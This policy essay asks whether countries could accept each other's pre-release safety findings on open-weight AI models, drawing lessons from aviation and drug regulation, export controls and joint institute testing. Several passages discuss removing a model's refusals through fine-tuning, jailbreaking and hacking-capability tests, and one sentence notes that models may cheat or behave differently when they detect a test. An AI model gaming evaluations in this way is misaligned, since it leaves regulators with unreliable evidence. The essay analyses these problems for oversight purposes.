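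In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the aircraft dived into the sea. The FAA told airlines to remind their pilots how to respond, and Boeing began work on a software fix. An FAA analysis that winter estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA left the aircraft in service, and the estimate became public only a year later. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after MCAS again acted on a false reading. All 157 people on board died (Castanet, *Canada green-lights latest Gulfstream business jets after Trump tariff threat*), and the two crashes together killed 346 people.

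The United States grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after many other countries had, although by custom the state of design acts first. China and Indonesia grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, while the FAA told foreign authorities that it still considered the type airworthy. Singapore, Australia and Britain barred it on 12 March, and EASA then did the same for the whole European Union. That evening the FAA said it had no basis for grounding the aircraft. On 13 March Canada closed its airspace to the type, citing new satellite data on the flight paths, and the United States grounded it a few hours later.

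The European grounding did not break the 2011 agreement, since Article 15 had reserved the power to act. Most of these regulators had accepted an American judgement about the design two years earlier, but they rejected a later one within three days of the crash, before investigators had established the cause. They could change course so easily because an aircraft needs permission for every flight, whereas a published model does not need permission each time someone runs it.

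That April the FAA asked a group of outside experts to examine how it had certified the aircraft's flight controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, led by a former chairman of the US accident investigation board, included officials from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, including those of China, Indonesia, Canada and the EU. It reported in October 2019 that Boeing's documents had described MCAS only in fragments, so the FAA had known too little about it to assess it independently. The reviewers also found too few FAA specialists overseeing Boeing, and signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on employees making findings for the government.

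These faults arose inside the home country's certification system, and a foreign authority reading the finished certificate could not have seen most of them. A conventional validation might still have caught the problem if someone had asked what would happen when the one sensor failed. We cannot know whether EASA would have asked, but it could not have asked about a version of MCAS that nobody had properly described to the FAA.

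EASA would not rely on the FAA's assessment of the repaired aircraft. In September 2019 its director, Patrick Ky, told a committee of the European Parliament that EASA would not delegate approval of the design changes to the FAA and would carry out its own broader review of the flight controls. He also wanted a full understanding of the two accidents and proper training for pilots. European pilots later flew their own tests.

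The FAA cleared the Boeing 737 MAX to fly again on 18 November 2020, and EASA did so on 27 January 2021. EASA's terms differed slightly. For example, it let crews switch off a stall warning triggered by a faulty sensor, and it temporarily barred one kind of high-precision landing approach. Canada also set its own conditions. China, the first country to ground the aircraft, did not approve the changes until December 2021.

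### Validation after the crashes

Congress passed a law tightening delegation in December 2020. Among other things, it requires the FAA to approve the individual company employees who make findings on its behalf. Europe and Canada couldn't change the American system, but they could decide how much of the FAA's work to check.

According to Sofema Aviation Services (2026), a training company, EASA had been moving towards very little involvement in validating American aircraft, but now looks much more closely at new Boeing programmes such as the 777X, especially at flight controls, avionics and the way pilots interact with them. Gradek describes the same shift in Canada, where inspectors now want to go through a foreign design "like a fine-tooth comb". A training company's blog and one academic are thin evidence for the size of the change, but their accounts are consistent with how EASA and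 Canada handled the MAX's return to service.

The formal framework survived, and the FAA's *US-EU Safety Agreement* lists a seventh revision of the procedures, which took effect in November 2023, and an amendment effective from June 2025. The authorities still use acceptance and validation, but have changed how closely they review each other's certificates. They could do this without renegotiating because technical validation had always let the second authority ask more questions. An AI agreement that offered only full acceptance or none would lack that flexibility, so a partner with growing doubts would have to ignore them or pull out.

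Home regulators for AI would probably rely on developers' own tests for some of their evidence, since developers know their models best and have the computing power to run the tests. A partner country that accepted the regulator's finding would then be relying indirectly on those tests. Drafters could require each finding to record who ran each test and whether the model had changed since. For the 737 MAX, such a record would have had to show that MCAS had become more powerful after the FAA's early review.

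### Gulfstream, Bombardier and the threat to decertify

An authority is free to examine a foreign aircraft more closely, but the manufacturer may mistake its caution for protectionism. Canada's regulator, Transport Canada, spent years on four business jets made by the American company Gulfstream, whose main rival is Bombardier of Montreal. The FAA certified the G500 in 2018, the G600 in 2019, the G700 in 2024 and the G800 in 2025. Canada had approved none of them by the start of 2026.

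According to Gradek, Transport Canada was concerned that fuel could freeze in very cold conditions. The FAA shared some of this concern. Associated Press' *Canada approves latest Gulfstream business jets after Trump tariff threat* (2026) reports that the FAA certified the G700 and G800 only conditionally, and that Gulfstream had until the end of 2026 to prove that the jets worked properly where ice might form in the fuel system. Gradek also blamed the delay on staff losses and on the stricter checks that followed the MAX crashes.

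On 29 January 2026 President Trump wrote on social media that the United States was "hereby decertifying" Bombardier's Global Express jets and every other aircraft made in Canada. The post, quoted in International Business Times' *Trump Demands Bombardier Build Jets in America or Lose U.S. Sales*, also threatened a 50% tariff on Canadian aircraft. White House officials later said that the ban would apply only to new aircraft, not to the more than 5,400 Canadian-made planes and helicopters already registered in the United States. Experts doubted that a president could decertify aircraft, since the FAA normally makes that decision. Gradek said that decertifying aircraft for trade reasons would be unprecedented.

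A few days later Canada's transport department said it was working with the FAA and both manufacturers on a solution that "protects safety and regulatory integrity" (Bloomberg, *Canada Seeks to Resolve Gulfstream Dispute After Trump Threat*, 2026). Canada certified the G500 and G600 on 15 February (Morrison, *Transport Canada certifies Gulfstream G500 and G600 jets*, 2026) and the other two on 23 February. The United States never carried out the decertification or imposed the tariff (The Korea Times, *Trump says Canada's Bombardier cannot sell in US unless it builds there*, 2026).

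The transport minister, Steven MacKinnon, denied that politics had influenced the approvals and said that Gulfstream's applications had been at various stages. The other evidence is mixed. Twenty-five days after a threat to its own aircraft industry, Canada approved two jets whose manufacturer had not yet satisfied the FAA's icing requirements. But EASA had already certified the G700 and G800, according to Journal de l'Aviation's *Transport Canada validates Gulfstream G500, G600, G700 and G800 certifications* (2026), so Canada was joining another cautious regulator rather than setting a lower standard. Richard Leblanc, a governance professor at York University, asked Transport Canada to explain the circumstances. Without an explanation, outsiders cannot tell whether the threat sped up a nearly finished decision or changed its outcome.

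Trump's charge of protectionism is also hard to settle. He said in August that Canada had refused to certify the jets for ten years to protect Bombardier, but the FAA had approved the oldest of them only about eight years earlier. Transport Canada did not directly answer when The Canadian Press asked about the motive. Such a charge is hard to disprove when the regulator's country is home to the applicant's chief competitor, and most countries with the expertise to test frontier AI models probably also have developers of their own.

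The approvals did not end the dispute either. In September, after trade talks broke down, Trump said Bombardier could sell no more planes in the United States unless it built them there. He dropped the idea in October. The Canadian Press' *‘We’re not hurting them’* (2026) reports that he said he did not want to hurt a company that employs 1,500 people in Wichita, Kansas. The report does not suggest that any aviation agreement influenced his decision.

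Canada was not a party to the EU–US agreement, but its text shows how a drafter could limit such threats. A side that wants to suspend acceptance must first consult the other, then give written reasons, and can suspend only the approvals in dispute. A dispute over Gulfstream's fuel systems would not entitle the United States to reject an unrelated Airbus. Immediate action under Article 15 must concern safety. Either side could still end the whole agreement on 60 days' notice without giving a reason, though certificates already granted under it would stay valid.

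## Finding a point of control when weights can be copied anywhere

Canadian buyers could not register a Gulfstream G500 for more than seven years after the FAA approved the jet. FAA approval does not by itself allow an aircraft to be registered in Canada, so Canada could wait until it was satisfied. Drug regulators can also delay or refuse approval. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other countries can do almost nothing to keep the model out, so accepting a foreign safety finding on a model would expose them to much more risk than accepting one on a drug or an aircraft.

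### Where a country can still refuse a drug or an aircraft

Suppose an inspector in the home country passes a drug factory with a contaminated filling line, and a partner country accepts the report. To sell the drug there, the company still needs a marketing licence, which the partner's regulator can refuse or later suspend. Each batch must then pass a release check. In the EU, a specially trained professional called a qualified person certifies every batch before it goes on sale, and government laboratories also test batches of vaccines. Customs officers can hold a shipment at the port, and the FDA can list a foreign factory so that officers detain its products without examining them. The regulator can also tell pharmacists to stop dispensing the drug. Patients use up their pills within weeks or months, so most new harm ends soon after the supply stops.

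Countries can control aircraft at a similar series of points. A country can decline to approve a foreign design or to register a particular aircraft. It can refuse a foreign airline permission to operate there, and it can close its airspace to a particular model, as many countries did to the 737 MAX within days of the second crash. Aircraft are also few, large and easy to track, and they can't fly for long without airports, fuel and mechanics.

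An authority that accepts a foreign finding therefore gives up one check but keeps several others. If the finding is wrong, the remaining checks usually let officials limit the damage, though they did not prevent the two MAX crashes, which killed 346 people.

### The same checks on a file of weights

| Where a country can refuse | Drug | Aircraft | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving the product | Marketing licence | Approval of the design | The country can refuse, but people can still download the file |
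| Approving each item | Batch release | Registration of each aircraft | Copies are identical, and nobody counts them |
| At the border | Customs | Airspace | A download looks like any other large transfer of data |
| At the point of use | Pharmacy | Permission for the airline | Anyone with suitable computers can run the file in private |

At one byte per weight, a model with two trillion weights takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. Other sites and users can keep copies, known as mirrors. In 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model on a file-sharing network about a week after Meta began giving them to approved researchers. Meta had not chosen an open release, but it still couldn't get the file back.

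Modified versions are also hard to block. A filter can recognise a file by its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the contents, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. People routinely alter published models to compress them for cheaper computers or to train them for particular jobs, so a country that blocked the approved file would still have to recognise every modified version. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, warn that users can bypass a released model's safeguards through such further training or through jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that the model ignores its restrictions.

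Running a model in private leaves no record that a regulator could inspect. Cost limits who can do it. Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. A hobbyist can't afford that, but a well-funded criminal group or a foreign intelligence service can, and compressed versions need less hardware.

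Because weights can be copied anywhere, a Canadian approval of an open-weight release would in practice serve as an approval for Japan and every other country, including those outside the agreement. A Japanese refusal would have much less effect, since it would bind only developers and companies within reach of Japanese law.

Import control, a country's power to keep a foreign product off its own market, may be enough to prevent some harms. If a model gives bad medical advice or leaks customers' data, most of the danger comes from its use by hospitals and companies that obey the law, and they would respect a national ban. Hackers would ignore one, so import control works worst against deliberate misuse, which is the main reason governments give for testing these models before release.

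### What an importing country can still reach

Most people who want a published model get it from a hosting site such as Hugging Face, an American company, or ModelScope, which Alibaba runs in China. A government with authority over a site can order it to take a model down. That deters casual users and makes very large files harder to find, but the order doesn't bind sites in other countries. Lawfare, a US website on law and national security, describes a US debate over whether to hold companies liable for hosting Chinese models. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has said sanctions are "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations responded with a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models.

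Cloud companies may be a better point of control, because few users own hardware that can run the largest models. Amazon's cloud service made GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Zhipu (also called Z.ai), generally available in October 2026, according to Global Times (2026), and Microsoft has offered DeepSeek's R1 model to its cloud customers. A government could tell either company to drop a model from its catalogue. Stopping customers who rent bare machines and load the weights themselves would be much harder, because the cloud company would have to look inside their systems to notice.

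Governments can also bar their own agencies from using a developer's products. The same Global Times article cites a US Department of Energy notice of 27 October 2026, which said that the Department of Homeland Security had ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek products and services from their systems and exclude them from procurement, for reasons that included data security and supply chain risks. The newspaper is Chinese state media, but it attributes the order to a specific American notice. Such a ban can protect an agency's data and lose DeepSeek some customers. It can't keep DeepSeek's weights from hackers like those CrowdStrike described, and it didn't stop private American companies from using R1 through Microsoft.

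The European Union has the broadest legal power of this kind. Its AI Act counts a direct download as one way of placing a model on the European market, and applies to developers wherever they are based. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, or individual calculations. Under Article 93 the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, and can fine a developer that doesn't comply. The fines give Alibaba a reason to obey because it does business in Europe, but a small laboratory with no European customers or assets could ignore them. Even a cooperative developer could only take down its own upload and ask others to delete their copies.

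### American export law and the exemption for published work

Origin control is a country's power to stop a product from leaving its developer or its territory, so it acts before the first copy gets out. Its most developed form is export law, which lets a government require a licence before a technology goes abroad. But export law commonly exempts information that is already public, and an open-weight release makes a model public.

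On 13 January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration brought model weights under American export control. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) explains that a company would have needed a licence to send abroad the weights of any closed-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, about twice what the most advanced models of the time had used. If the recipient had its headquarters outside the United States and 18 trusted partners, officials would have started from a presumption of refusal.

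The rule didn't cover open-weight models, so a developer would have needed permission to license its weights to one company in India but not to publish them for the whole world. The rule also excluded any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best open-weight model, because there was no point in guarding a capability that anyone could download. If a Chinese laboratory had published a model as capable as a closed one trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, American controls would no longer have applied to any closed model trained with fewer operations than that.

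The rule reached further than anything else discussed here in that it applied to closed weights that foreign companies produced abroad, if they had trained the model on advanced chips under American export control. It was never tested, because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it was rescinding the rule.

American export regulations still exempt software that is already widely available, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. The exemption exists partly because the Constitution protects free speech, and it would probably cover a model soon after its developer published the weights. An American licence requirement for open weights would therefore have to apply before the upload, and a developer would probably challenge it as a restraint on speech.

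In 2026 the Commerce Department showed how tightly it could restrict models that a company still holds. On 12 June it told Anthropic by letter that the company needed a licence to export Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to any foreign person, including foreigners inside the United States. Users reached both models through Anthropic's service and never received the weights. Khawam recounts that Anthropic couldn't verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide. On 6 July a trade bulletin from a Shenzhen government centre listed the order's revocation among the week's news.

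Harvard Law Review doubts that the order was lawful. The Commerce Department cited a provision about military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied the restriction to all foreign nationals. American rules also treat handing over a technology as an export, whereas users of a hosted model see only its answers. The department might reply that a rival can train its own model on enough of those answers, a practice called distillation. The journal finds this unconvincing because the rules already exclude a merely theoretical chance of access. A lawsuit filed on 23 June also disputed the department's authority.

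That objection is much weaker for weights. Someone who receives them has the working model, and according to Harvard Law Review, giving a person access to them probably counts as releasing technology. A similar letter sent shortly before an open-weight release might therefore be easier to defend legally than the one Anthropic received, at least until the weights were public. Only the United States has this power, though, and a partner that had already approved the model could not stop Washington from using it.

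### China's draft of October 2026

Since 2001, China has kept a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only under licence. In 2020 Beijing added algorithms to it after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business. The draft of 16 October 2026 would add 23 AI technologies, banning the export of six and requiring a licence for 17. The banned ones include systems that write and disguise malicious code and could attack critical infrastructure or government networks.

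For large models, the licence would cover the weights and other core technology, such as unpublished source code and designs. A model would need to meet only one of three tests:

- It took at least 10^26 operations to train. No Chinese model released by 20 October had reached that, according to ChinaTalk, which cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI. The largest had used about 2 × 10^25, a fifth of the threshold, though enough for the European presumption of systemic risk.
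- It has at least two trillion parameters. Epoch AI counts four such Chinese models since mid-2024, among them Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. DeepSeek's models are smaller.
- It ranks among the world's top ten at the time of export. The draft names no ranking body and allows rankings by overall performance, specialised abilities, usage, safety or training efficiency.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) links the size and ranking tests to models trained on "important data", a Chinese legal category for information that might harm national security or the economy if leaked. But Jincheng Tongda & Neal and Akin treat training on important data as a separate ground for control. On their reading, a model trained entirely on harmless public text would still need a licence if it was big enough.

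The size test is the most likely to apply, but developers know how to avoid it. They choose how many parameters a model has, and could aim for 1.9 trillion. But they also have reasons to build larger models, and Alibaba said in September that it planned some with five to ten trillion parameters. The ranking test is harder to plan for, because a developer can't know when it starts training which ten models will lead which list when it finishes.

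The draft defines the controlled models broadly but makes them easy to publish, since open releases would qualify for automatic licensing. The commerce ministry's spokesperson also said that the controls would not cover online access to a restricted model through an app or an API. Installing the model on servers abroad would count as an export, with automatic licensing where the risk was relatively controllable, such as on the developer's own overseas cloud. A Chinese company might therefore face a harder review for installing a model on one foreign bank's servers than for releasing it openly.

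The exemption for technology in the public domain is broader than automatic licensing, which is available only for the 17 restricted technologies. According to Akin's summary, the exemption covers every AI entry, including the banned ones. A company that published a banned hacking tool might well be punished, but others could presumably then export the tool freely. ChinaTalk also sees an incentive for companies to rush out models above the thresholds before the rule becomes final. The draft seems intended to protect Chinese intellectual property without hurting the open-weight releases that have won Chinese companies users abroad, and ChinaTalk groups the draft's entry on frontier models with the intellectual-property protections.

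Of these measures, only the interim registration duty is known to have taken effect. The consultation on the catalogue changes closed on 15 November 2026, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, and no notice of their adoption is known. Since 16 October, the registration duty has applied to technology sales, foreign takeovers of the technology's owner and licences for use abroad, including exports already under way on that day. Jincheng Tongda & Neal gives the licensing of model weights as an example, and cautions companies against relying on the promised exemptions before the final text appears.

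DeepSeek and MiniMax, the first companies to register, seem to have had an easy time. According to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, they smoothly completed registration and had completed their open-source releases and overseas licensing, all within a week of the duty taking effect. English-language coverage made the registration sound like a grant of permission, but the Chinese wording suggests a filing requirement and gives no sign that anyone examined the models for danger.

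Still, Beijing could turn the filing into a real approval requirement with few changes. It would already have a list, thresholds, a form and an established practice of registration, and could withdraw automatic approval for one kind of model. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, whom Shivam cites, thinks it is unclear what immediate clearance will mean in practice. He also warns that new compliance requirements could delay or prevent partnerships between Chinese developers and global cloud companies. A government could use the same system to expand safety review or to gain leverage in trade talks, and a foreign partner might not be able to tell which it was doing.

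### Developers who held back

The draft may already have changed what Chinese companies publish. Ding and Anderson reported in November that Alibaba had launched the newest version of its flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights. Tencent had reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot had done much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The draft would let nearly every open release through, so if it did prompt these changes, origin control may work partly through companies' guesses about what their government wants.

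The timing supports that reading, but other explanations fit too. Zhipu carried out security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the draft. Chinese planners had also promised new safety standards, and Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, has said publicly that models' cyber abilities will become capable of real harm. Alibaba also has a commercial reason to withhold weights, because it can charge for access to a model that customers can't download. The draft doesn't require developers to withhold weights, and if anything it makes publishing them simple. The case for its influence is stronger on hacking abilities, which the proposed ban directly concerns.

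Unlike any border control, removing dangerous abilities before release gives every copy the same limits at the start. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that leaving offensive hacking material out of the training data was a good but imperfect compromise between cost and effectiveness. A skilled user might restore some of the ability through further training. A safety finding that recorded only the published model's test score would miss this unless the testers had also tried to restore the removed ability.

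Foreign governments can't order any of these choices. Webster argues that Beijing can certainly stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, by law or otherwise, and infers that it did not regard the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 as unacceptable risks. He says the government wants both openness and control and hasn't decided how to balance them. A country that relies on China to control releases at the source therefore depends on China's judgement of the risk, which will take into account the goodwill and market share that open releases have brought.

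### Controlling the computers that train the model

Training compute is the only point where a foreign government can act before the weights exist. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reports that a US rule took effect on 19 November 2026 for some data centres abroad. It covers those that give customers remote use of advanced chips on a large scale, if the customer has its headquarters in China or another restricted place. Under guidance issued on 1 December, some operators already providing these services need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, and officials will decide each request separately.

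Early reports suggest that the rule could slow Chinese releases. Reuters reported on 26 November that Zhipu's GLM-5.5, originally expected that month, was behind schedule, and one unnamed source said the American restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. VOA cites a person familiar with Moonshot's operations as saying that losing all overseas computing power could stretch the gap between the company's major releases from about six months to more than a year. These are forecasts by people close to the companies, made within weeks of the rule taking effect. American developers were also cutting off distillation at the time. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects that to affect updates to existing models sooner, and the limits on computing power to matter more for the long training runs behind a new flagship.

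The effect on each developer depends on where it trains. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, says that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily than others on data centres abroad, while other Chinese developers combine Nvidia chips with domestic hardware. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its chips. Chan expects the gap with leading American models to widen in the near term, but thinks the move to domestic chips could make Chinese developers less vulnerable over time. If he is right, the control will weaken as developers adapt.

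As VOA describes it, the rule depends on where a customer has its headquarters and how much computing it rents, not on whether the model is dangerous or the developer means to publish the weights, so it delays harmless models along with risky ones. In principle, officials reviewing requests one by one could require a safety test before release as a condition of permission, though no such condition is known. If the United States and its partners adopted one, they would gain some leverage over developers whose own governments had joined no agreement, for as long as those developers needed to rent the partners' computers.

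## Choosing which safety findings partners would accept

If one government tested a model before its developer published the weights, other governments could use the result. They would first have to agree on what to accept, which could range from a test method to a full release approval. The options below are inferences from drug and aviation agreements.

### From a test method to a release approval

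| What partners accept | What they would have to share | Closest drug or aviation practice |
|---|---|---|
| Test method | Test questions, instructions to the model, scoring rules | ICH guidelines |
| Raw test result | Scores, full logs, the exact model version and settings | A finding that an aircraft part meets a particular rule |
| Inspection of the developer or test laboratory | Inspection reports, including trade secrets and security weaknesses | Drug factory inspections under the EU–US agreement |
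| Risk judgement | Evidence, reasoning and perhaps intelligence about likely attackers | Joint reviews of new drugs, after which each regulator decides for itself |
| Release approval | All of the above, plus a common view of how much risk to tolerate | Acceptance of routine aircraft design changes; drug approvals between EU countries |

Accepting a test method is a form of harmonisation and commits a country to very little. But sharing the test questions takes some trust, because a developer that obtains them can train a model to pass. Canada's AI Safety Institute argues for as much openness as possible but would withhold cyber test sets and methods of defeating safeguards, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute. Two governments could exchange such material in confidence. The American benchmark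 is classified, so the US government would first have to decide which foreign officials may see it.

A partner could accept a raw factual result, such as that a model solved 12 of 40 exercises with its refusals removed, and still refuse to approve the release. The FDA and the EMA agreed that Aduhelm reduced amyloid plaques but disagreed on whether to approve it.

An inspection helps a partner decide whether to believe the records. Inspectors might check that the laboratory kept complete logs, that nobody leaked the test questions to the developer, and that the developer protected the weights from theft. Checking that the published product matches the tested one would be easier than it is for drugs, because the laboratory can record the digital fingerprint of the file it tested and anyone can compare it with the file the developer published.

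A risk judgement combines test results with a forecast of who will use the model and what they will manage to do with it. Two governments could agree on every test score and still make different forecasts, since a hacking tool is more dangerous to a country with badly defended hospitals. A partner that accepts a release approval also accepts the home regulator's view of how much risk is worth taking.

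Official cooperation has barely reached the first row of the table. On 13 October 2026 Britain and Canada said they would develop interoperable standards "to enable recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices", according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). They also plan to explore coordinated evaluations and to use Five Eyes intelligence alliance channels for sensitive reporting. The announcement does not commit either country to accepting the other's test results.

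*Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) lists mutual recognition of evaluation results as an option for close collaboration between the British institute and the EU's AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models. But it suggests that each side separately run the tests that need sensitive information or access to the model, and that each fit its risk thresholds to domestic priorities. The joint tests it proposes would take place after a model was on the market, which would be too late to affect the release of open weights.

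### What a test of open weights has to establish

When a model runs on the developer's servers, testers can count protections such as filters and account bans in its favour, and assess what a hostile user could get out of the service as it stands. Published weights come without those protections, so testers have to assess what a determined person could turn the model into.

Users can train away a published model's refusals, so a high refusal rate is weak evidence that the model will be safe. Testers would have to remove the refusals and then measure what the model can do. They would have to remove them carefully, because clumsy retraining can damage the model's other abilities and make it look less dangerous than it is.

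Further training can also add abilities. A criminal group could train a published model on hacking exercises, including material that some developers now leave out of their training data. A regulator can imitate this by giving specialists a fixed budget of money, computing power and time to make the model as dangerous as they can. A small budget might represent a lone criminal but not a foreign intelligence service, while a large one costs more and leaves a more dangerous model in the laboratory. Partners that used the same exercises with different budgets would therefore be measuring different things.

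OpenAI ran a test of this kind before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers trained the larger model to do as well as possible on biology and hacking tasks. They reported that it still did worse than o3, a closed model the company had already rated below its "high" risk level. OpenAI was testing its own product, so a foreign regulator would probably want a public body to repeat the test.

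Improvements in tools are harder to allow for. A model that can only answer questions becomes more useful to an attacker when other software lets it run commands, read the results and try again, and that software keeps improving. A company can retest a hosted model when better tools appear and tighten its controls, but a regulator has to decide on open weights before those tools exist and can be tested. It could allow for them by giving the model more time and more attempts than attackers could use today, and by setting the limit for release some way below the level of capability it considers dangerous. The size of that margin is a guess, and two careful regulators could easily choose different ones.

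A regulator would also need to compare the result with models that people can already download, because refusing a model that adds nothing to what those models can do prevents no harm. The comparison would go out of date whenever another developer published a better model, so a partner would have to check the date of any finding it accepted.

### Why two competent testers get different scores

A model's score depends partly on choices the testers make. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which brings together government bodies from nine countries and the EU, issued guidance on running tests. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) lists many choices that can change a result. Testers decide how to word the instructions and how much reasoning the model may do before it answers. They set its "temperature",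 which controls how random its choice of words is. They may also use a cloud company's copy of the model, which can be less capable than the original if the company has compressed it to save money.

Testers also have to decide how to count repeated attempts. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each independent try, its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that succeeds on 10% of tries therefore has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten, so one laboratory could correctly report 10% and another 65% for the same model. For misuse, the higher figure is often more relevant, because an attacker who can retry freely needs to succeed only once.

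A tester who tries only one plain set of instructions may miss abilities that better instructions would bring out, while one who keeps adjusting the instructions on the same questions used for the final score will report a figure that is too high. NAAIMES recommends using separate questions for each step and suggests, as a rule of thumb, 70–80% for adjustment and 20–30% for the final run. Models can also cheat, for instance by finding the answers online, and may behave differently when something in the questions suggests a test.

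A regulator that accepts another's findings should worry most about too little testing effort, because it makes a dangerous model look safe. The home regulator could produce a reassuring score without falsifying anything, just by stopping its tests early. A partner could detect this only if it received the full logs and settings along with the score.

### What the joint exercises found

The best evidence on whether national institutes can reproduce one another's results comes from three exercises run by the network, which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025.

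In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on school maths problems and a reading test that includes questions with no answer. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports that the institutes' maths scores at first differed by more than five percentage points, although all three had asked the model to reason step by step and shown it eight worked examples. They compared code and logs and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the final answer and in the maximum answer length. Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, compared with 94.8% for Britain and 96.4% for the United States.

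On the reading test, the British institute scored the model at 73.3 out of 100, Singapore at 77.5 and the American institute at 82.7. The scores differed because the American institute had spent more time improving its instructions and had asked for step-by-step reasoning, while the other two used basic instructions. With a pass mark of 80, the same model would have passed in one country and failed in two. The network acknowledged that the maths and reading tests were probably too easy to show differences between strong models, but the effort put into instructions affects scores on harder tests as well.

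The second exercise dates from February 2025, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. It covered two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including English, Japanese, Telugu and Kiswahili. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts on subjects such as violent crime and privacy. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people who knew the language checked its verdicts. The people and the AI judge disagreed in more than 5% of cases in six languages, and in 18.9% of cases in Japanese. Most often, they disagreed because the judge accepted an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful information.

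Differences in national law caused some of the trouble. Canadian reviewers judged the Cantonese answers by Canadian rules, and found that a prompt meant to test copyright abuse was no longer valid because the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* had expired in Canada in 2016. Such differences would probably matter less for hacking, where a test can check whether the model found a hidden password, than for harms that depend on local rules.

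In the third exercise, the institutes tested agents, which are AI systems that can plan and use tools. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks involving fraud and leaks of private information, which the institutes ran in nine languages. Two AI judges disagreed with the human reviewers more often than the judge in the earlier exercise had. Depending on the language, one disagreed in 15–36% of cases and the other in 23–41%. The judges were usually more lenient than the reviewers, who sometimes disagreed among themselves about whether a record of an agent's actions showed harm.

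The British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office also ran two openly released models, called E and F in the report, through 119 hacking exercises, varying one setting at a time. Changing the instructions or removing one of the tools made no significant difference, and doubling the amount of text the models could process from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (fragments of words) produced almost no extra successes. The choice of exercises mattered most, and one set was much harder than the other. These findings suggest that partners could agree on a sensible range for many settings, at least for models no stronger than these.

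Model F solved 45 of the 79 exercises in the easier set on some attempts and failed them on others, so a laboratory that ran each exercise once could easily have got a different result. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's. The instructions for one exercise named a file that did not exist, which caused four of its ten attempts to fail. According to the results section, Model E did worse at higher temperatures and Model F was unaffected. The summary of key findings reverses the two models, so a partner that received only the summary would have set the temperature for the wrong one.

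The institutes set out to improve their methods, and they shared code and talked throughout, so none of this was a blind trial of reproducibility, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). They showed that they can find out why their results differ when they share their files, but they did not test whether one institute's result would hold up if another received only the final number. The reported methods did not include training away a model's safeguards, and China, whose companies publish many of the leading open-weight models, is not a member of the network. The third exercise, published in July 2025, appears to be the latest by the whole network. Korea and Singapore have since reported a joint test of whether agents leak data, according to Singapore AISI's *An Evaluation of Data Leakage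 Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*.

On this evidence, partners would have some basis for accepting a raw result if it came with its logs and code and they could rerun part of the test. The exercises offer little support for accepting a score alone, and none for accepting another country's judgement of risk, because no exercise asked the institutes to judge risk.

### What the July 2026 guidance leaves unresolved

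The NAAIMES guidance covers automated tests, in which a program or another model grades the answers. Under it, testers should define in advance what they are measuring, record every change to the test, and keep full logs along with the model version, the cloud provider and whether the safeguards were on. They should also compare AI judges' grades with people's on a sample of answers, which addresses a weakness found in the joint exercises. An agreement could adopt most of this as the minimum contents of a test report.

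The document is less firm on the conflict between comparing results and drawing out a model's full ability. It says that testers should always score answers in the same way, but that how far they standardise the instructions should depend on their purpose, since instructions that suit one model may suit another badly. A regulator deciding on an open-weight release wants to know the most that a model can do, which argues for tailoring the instructions to each model. Partners then could not write one fixed test and compare the scores. They might instead agree on a minimum effort, measured in hours of expert time or spending on computing, though the guidance sets no such figure.

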